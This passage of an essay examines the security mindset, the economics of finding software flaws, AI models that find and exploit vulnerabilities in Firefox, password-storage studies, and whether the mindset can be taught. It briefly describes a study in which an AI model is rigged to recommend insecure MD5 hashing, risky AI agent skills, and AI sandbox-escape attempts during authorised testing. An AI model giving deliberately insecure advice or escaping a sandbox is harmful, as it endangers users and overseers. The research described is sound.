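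*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) used a larger set of reports. In the versions ordinary people use, testers rediscovered 8.63 per cent of the flaws in Chromium, the project behind Chrome, and 9.27 per cent of those in Firefox. The RAND Corporation studied flaws that their finders had kept private, so its data is closer to Paddy's situation. RAND put the chance of two people finding the same flaw at about 5.7 per cent a year, according to a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. If the annual rate held steady, about a third would be found again in that time.

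We can't use these percentages directly in Anderson's formula, because nobody knows how many hours the testers spent and later testers can't find a flaw that has already been fixed. The browser studies also compare people who report flaws with one another, not with criminals. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between the types of flaw that outside testers report, company staff find and attackers exploit, so the flaws found by defenders and attackers may overlap less than those found by two friendly testers. Anderson's 1 per cent looks low as a general estimate, but the measurements support his main point that most flaws one party finds don't appear in another party's reports.

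### Is one flaw enough?

In Anderson's example, Paddy needs only one bug to reach the informers, but an attacker targeting a modern web browser usually needs more than one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox runs each site's content in a sandbox, a process with very limited access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over that process still needs another flaw to get out of it, and often more to get past the operating system's defences.

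In Schneier's attack trees, these would be steps that must all succeed, so the defender can stop the attack by fixing any one of them. If an attack needs three flaws and the defender has independently found and fixed half of all flaws, the attack has a 1 in 8 chance of surviving. If the defender has fixed only a tenth of them, the chance is 73 per cent. Layers therefore help most when the defender is good at finding flaws. Even then, an attacker who has several ways out of the sandbox can switch to another when one stops working.

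Defenders also reply that an intruder still has work to do once he is in. He has to look around, gain more access, find the valuable data and copy it, and one mistake may give him away. If he takes ten steps and each carries an independent 10 per cent risk of detection, he has only a 35 per cent chance of completing them all unnoticed. This reverses Schneier's argument, because the attacker now has to get everything right. But the reply holds only if somebody is watching and can act in time. A bank that notices a fraud may be able to reverse the payment. The British Army couldn't recover its informers' names once Paddy had read them, so with a secret like that the defender has to detect the intruder before the last step.

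### What happens when testing gets cheap?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities and write working attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations. Mozilla used it on Firefox. Its engineers had tried earlier models, but these raised too many false alarms. They got better results by giving models tools to write and run test cases, so that a model could check whether a suspected vulnerability was real before reporting it.

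Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, including 271 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found for a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 bugs in Firefox 148, according to heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI*. Mozilla assigns a high rating based on the kind of crash a bug causes, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone had built a working attack. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. A table with more than 65,535 rows was enough to trigger one of them, which years of automated testing with random inputs had missed.

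Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to SecurityWeek. If so, the change at Firefox was like giving Brian more hours rather than a new kind of skill. Attackers can use AI too, so the table applies Anderson's original inputs to a case where it speeds up both sides equally. The calculation is not Anderson's, and it assumes that Brian immediately fixes whatever he finds.

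| Testing speeds up by a factor of | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Brian's chance of having found any one of them | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Cheaper testing helps Paddy at first, because Brian knows so few of the bugs that nearly everything Paddy finds is new. Once testing is more than 100 times cheaper, Paddy's finds keep growing in proportion to his testing, but the share of them that Brian has missed shrinks exponentially. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes the same change as a move from "sparse" to "dense" sampling, and expects it to favour defence in the end, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. A commenter on Schneier's blog, "somebody", argued that the offence always wins if AI finds a random bug with 1 per cent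 effectiveness, which is true in the first row of the table but not in the last.

Brian's advantage in the lower rows depends on fixing the bugs he finds. At a factor of 1,000 he finds nearly all the million bugs within a year, but if he can fix only 100,000 of them, Paddy can still use about 900 of his 1,000. In 2001 Anderson joked that Brian would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would start ignoring his mail, and a similar problem now exists. Organisations using Mythos reported more than 10,000 high or critical flaws within a month, according to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, and Anthropic said that the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Others checked a subset of the open-source findings, and 90.6 per cent of those were real.

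Firefox shows how much faster repairs would have to become. Atefi and colleagues found that its developers took 74 days on average to fix a flaw in the released version. At 25 new flaws a month, that leaves about 60 known but unfixed at any time. At 423 a month, it would leave about 1,000, and keeping the backlog at 60 would mean fixing each flaw in a little over four days on average. This is a rough illustration, since April was an exceptional month. Mozilla coped by having more than 100 people contribute code. It also benefited from Anderson's second way out. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which a program builds its objects. Mozilla had responded by locking prototypes by default, and it saw in its logs that the AI's many attempts to escape this way had failed.

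Users also have to install the fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Brian's discoveries can therefore give Paddy more bugs to use on a machine that is patched late. If the machine is never patched, all 1,000 of Paddy's bugs in the last row remain usable.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that whether attackers or defenders gain from AI depends largely on patching. They expect AI to favour the defence "eventually, probably", especially in phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update. They worry more about cars, fridges and electrical transformers, and recommend putting equipment that can't be patched behind a tightly controlled firewall instead of letting it connect freely to the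 internet.

Schneier's view has shifted somewhat over the years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), he already thought AI might overturn the attacker's longstanding advantage. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), he and his co-authors warned that it might instead shift the advantage entirely to attackers. That October, in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), he endorsed a forecast that attackers would lead for three to five years and defenders after that. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he again expects the short term to be dangerous, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it, but thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage. The table gives some support to that order of events, but it doesn't show how long the dangerous period will last, which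 depends on how fast people repair and update their systems.

Software testing has also become easier for people who are neither attackers nor defenders. Schneier's *Bloatware in Aftermarket Auto Parts* (2026) describes a Honda Civic owner who bought a cheap dashboard unit on Amazon and had Claude examine its software. The software included a call recorder, Baidu location services and a voice assistant that used about a third of the processing power even when idle. Schneier thought the most important point was that a random person could now do this kind of work.

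## Does a missing mindset explain insecure systems, and can it be taught?

Schneier blamed a lot of bad security on designers who never stop to notice how their systems might fail. Seven years earlier, Anderson had argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to a lack of technical measures. In his view, a company may understand how its product could fail and still have no reason to fix it.

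### Who pays for the fraud?

Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

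The American rule may have worked partly because banks that had to refund customers had a reason to find out where the money went. The bank in Hastings had less reason to, and it learned what its clerk had done only when he confessed. If this is right, liability gives people a reason to acquire the mindset. But the comparison covers only four countries, which differed in more than their rules about disputed withdrawals.

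Anderson expects trouble wherever the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. The ant farm company is an example, since it loses nothing when its ants go to the wrong house. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson thought a computer's owner might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect himself, but not $1 to stop his machine from attacking Amazon. The mindset wouldn't help here, because an owner who fully understood the attack would still have no reason to pay. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks the traffic came from, who could then press their users to install defences.

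Software companies have a further reason to neglect security. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to leave, so the first company to attract many users may win the whole market. Anderson describes the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational. A company that follows this policy could hire people with the security mindset and still ignore them.

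Customers often can't punish such a company because they can't tell which products are secure. Anderson uses the economists' example of a used car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't offer more than the average value of $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only the bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers are in the same position, as Schneier had pointed out in 1997, so a company that spends money on security will struggle to charge for it.

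Incentives don't explain everything, though. Yardville National Bank sent lists of its own weakest computers to donotreply.com, even though the bank stood to lose and a safe address would have cost it nothing. Schneier's explanation, a missing mindset, seems to fit this case much better. Schneier also considered economics, and had argued for years before 2008 that software companies should be liable for the damage their flaws cause. Liability gives a company a reason to look for flaws, but the company still needs people who are good at finding them.

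### What do programmers do when nobody mentions security?

Researchers at the University of Bonn tested this with passwords. A well-designed website puts each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and stores only the result, so a thief who copies the file doesn't get the passwords directly. When a user logs in, the site hashes what he types and compares the result with the stored one. A good design also mixes a random value, called a salt, into each password so that identical passwords produce different results.

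In two laboratory studies, 40 computer science students programmed the registration process for a university social network. Half were asked to store passwords securely, and the other half were given instructions that didn't mention security. Of the 28 students who failed to store passwords securely, 15 said they would have stored them securely for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this excuse by posing as a real employer, a start-up that had just lost the developer of its photo-sharing site. They hired 43 freelancers for €100 or €200 each, and left one out of the statistics because he suspected a study. The table shows how many freelancers stored passwords securely in their first submission.

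| Group | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers offered €100 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| Freelancers offered €200 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

Among the freelancers, asking for security multiplied the odds of a secure first attempt by about 6.5. The sample was small, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 1.4 and 37, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). The higher fee had no significant effect, although the groups were too small to rule one out. The fee result doesn't count against Anderson's argument, because neither fee made a freelancer liable if somebody later stole the passwords.

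The researchers then asked 18 freelancers who had stored passwords as plain text to store them securely. Twelve switched to hashing, including one who called it "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes. These twelve either knew how to do it or could find code to copy, so they had only needed to be asked. The other six lacked knowledge. Three encrypted the passwords, which leaves a key for a thief to find, and three used Base64, which rewrites text in other characters that anybody can convert back. One of the Base64 users was satisfied because "the clear password is not visible".

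Even among the 13 freelancers who stored passwords securely after being asked to at the start, five used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt, and each scored only 1 point out of 7.

Some of the 17 freelancers who weren't asked to protect the passwords, and didn't, probably lacked the security mindset, but that may not explain every case. Several freelancers thought it was the client's job to specify security, and one wanted another €20 to add it. Another noticed the problem and asked whether he should store the passwords securely, but submitted them in plain text before anyone had replied.

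Better tools can make up for some of this. Half the students used Spring, a programming framework with ready-made password storage. Among the students who attempted security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 points, while those without Spring scored between 2 and 6. Naiakshina and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gorski and others with 53 programmers. Some received a security warning and advice from the programming library, and 73 per cent of them improved their insecure code.

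Warnings work less well on people who trust the source of the bad code. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave a password task to 76 freelancers, most of whom worked with an AI assistant rigged to recommend MD5. Of those warned about the insecure suggestion, 32 per cent still accepted a weak design, often confidently. The warning gave them a reason to doubt the code, but they still needed enough knowledge to judge it.

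### Is it a talent?

The cryptographer John Kelsey thought some people simply had the attacker's mindset. He had worked with "stunningly brilliant people" who lacked it and with less brilliant people who were good at breaking things, and he didn't know how to teach it. Shostack (2008) quotes him in *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"* and replies that the best security analysts have talent but have also worked to develop it.

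For *The security mindset: characteristics, development, and consequences* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term. They divide the mindset into monitoring for anything odd, investigating whether it reveals a flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters. These parts develop in different ways, so it may be too simple to ask whether the mindset as a whole is innate. The student in Bellevue did all three, though Schneier counted evaluation as domain expertise.

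The professionals mostly spoke well of the mindset, but also described strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. Schneier mentions none of these problems when he says that everyone would benefit from the mindset. The interviews can't show that it makes people better at security, because the researchers chose people who already believed they had it.

*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* reviews earlier research, including a study in which 139 cybersecurity workers took a set of tests and their superiors rated their work. The ratings correlated with skill at detecting errors (0.23) and problem-solving ability (0.29), but not significantly with technical knowledge. This fits Schneier's view that expertise doesn't make the difference. But the correlations are weak (0.23 corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings), and people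 without enough technical knowledge may never have been hired.

The same review describes a study that found cybersecurity staff more suspicious than other military personnel, and more so the longer they had served in cyber roles. People may learn to be suspicious on the job, or trusting people may leave. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a study that followed the same people over time.

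Some evidence also goes against Schneier's claim that the habit is unnatural for engineers. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* examined what software developers write online about phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords. The developers questioned assumptions and thought about adversaries, much as the professionals in the interviews did. However, developers who discuss phishing on a forum are already worried about it, so they may not be typical.

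### Percival's mathematics exam

Percival's evidence that mathematics departments already teach the mindset is mostly his own experience. In *Security is Mathematics* he describes an introductory analysis course he took at Simon Fraser University in 1995. The first midterm was all proofs. A proof is wrong if it misses a case or makes one unwarranted assumption, even if its conclusion is true. The average mark was 29 per cent, and only three of about 40 students, including Percival, scored above 50 per cent.

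He argues that this is good preparation for security because the flaws that remain in working software are those that appear in rare cases, such as a huge input or a connection that closes at exactly the wrong time. When he writes security-critical code, he thinks about how he would prove it correct, which forces him to consider such cases. This method might catch flaws like the Firefox one triggered by an oversized table.

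But the low marks show that the exam was hard, which doesn't mean the course taught anyone to pass it. Percival says people often described the course as the one that decides who gets a mathematics degree. Mathematicians may therefore think this way partly because students who couldn't do so had to study something else.

A proof also holds only under its stated assumptions, and attackers look for a way around them. A correct proof that a smart card never transmits its secret key wouldn't have stopped the timing attacks. Percival could reply that the proof should have covered timing, and he does describe the mindset as questioning hidden assumptions. But students taking an analysis exam know what they may assume, while a security engineer has to work that out and may not notice an assumption until somebody breaks it.

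### What happens in the classroom?

Kohno told Xconomy, in *UW’s Tadayoshi Kohno on Computer Security*, that most of his students would never work in security. He had the more modest aim of getting them to ask "what if" when they saw a new system, so that they would know when to call in an expert. He thought this habit mattered much more than the technical details. A student could learn it from his course and still be unable to find the flaw in a parking meter.

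Shostack doubted that encouragement alone would achieve even this. He wrote in 2008 that security people had for years been telling everyone to think like attackers "and it hasn't helped". One reason, which Kelsey had pointed out, is that designers tend to like their own systems and look for reasons why an attack is impossible. Shostack's remedy was to have them draw a diagram of the system and check each part against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, such as impersonation and tampering with data. He gives no figures for how well this works, but it doesn't require an attacker's imagination.

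Structure may also keep that imagination under control. Kenneth Belva criticised the mindset in "The Misleading Nature of Schneier's Security Mindset". The course reading list *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling* assigns his critique and warns that the mindset can encourage paranoia, with people seeing the strangest risks everywhere. It asks students how threat modelling could put the mindset to rational use. Kohno's security reviews were one answer, because students had to judge the risks as well as list the weaknesses.

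Other teachers have tried to make students break rules. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a professor whose exam asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so students had to find a way to cheat to pass. In *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský and Cermak, 2018), undergraduates learned about network attacks by designing games for other students to play. The designers said they had gained a deep understanding, and the players rated the games very highly. Neither the designers' self-reports nor the players' ratings measure whether anyone got better at thinking like an adversary.

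Surveys before and after a course have a similar weakness. *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025) describes a course on threats to small and medium-sized businesses. By the end, students could give concrete examples of the threats they had studied, and they reported getting better at identifying vulnerabilities. But the Bonn study gives a reason to distrust such reports. In that study, 30 of the freelancers said they would store passwords securely without being told to, yet 14 of them had just submitted insecure code.

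*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar gap between confidence and preparation in a classroom exercise. Students had to decide whether to authorise an agent skill, which is a package of instructions, settings and code that an AI agent can use. Beforehand, they felt most confident about making that decision, perhaps because they had reviewed ordinary software before. But the code in the examples was always harmless, and the risks were in the instructions and settings. Afterwards, six respondents were more specific about what to check. The report concludes that the students needed only practice in applying their existing inspection habits to something unfamiliar.

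That is encouraging for teachers, but it describes students who had just finished the exercise. To test Schneier's claim properly, researchers would give students an unfamiliar system a year or more after the course, without mentioning security, and compare what they noticed with what similar students who hadn't taken the course noticed. No such study has turned up for Kohno's course or any other. Whether the mindset is hard to teach, as Schneier believes, therefore remains untested.

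### From passwords to AI

Yudkowsky's dialogue applies the mindset to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It quotes Schneier on how hard the mindset is to teach, then divides it into "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, and a deeper habit of making a system's safety depend on fewer assumptions. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the password file and hides the key, while someone with the deeper habit hashes the passwords so that there is no key to steal. Yudkowsky likewise thinks AI developers should make a system stop after a set amount of self-improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it could improve overnight.

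He suspects that many people will never learn the deeper habit. One reader, who had recently taken a computer security class, replied that Schneier's remark was the best evidence in the dialogue but was still weak, since Schneier seemed to teach mostly government and law. Exam marks in the reader's class also had a single peak, rather than the two you might expect if people either had the ability or didn't.

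The comparison has a more basic difficulty. Hashing lets a programmer remove an assumption because he can read the code and check what it stores. AI developers train their systems rather than writing out their behaviour, so they can't confirm by reading code that a system will stop when it should. Yudkowsky's rule removes the assumption about speed but still depends on the stopping mechanism working. He accepts that the mechanism might fail, but considers that a better problem than a system that does harm even when it works as intended.
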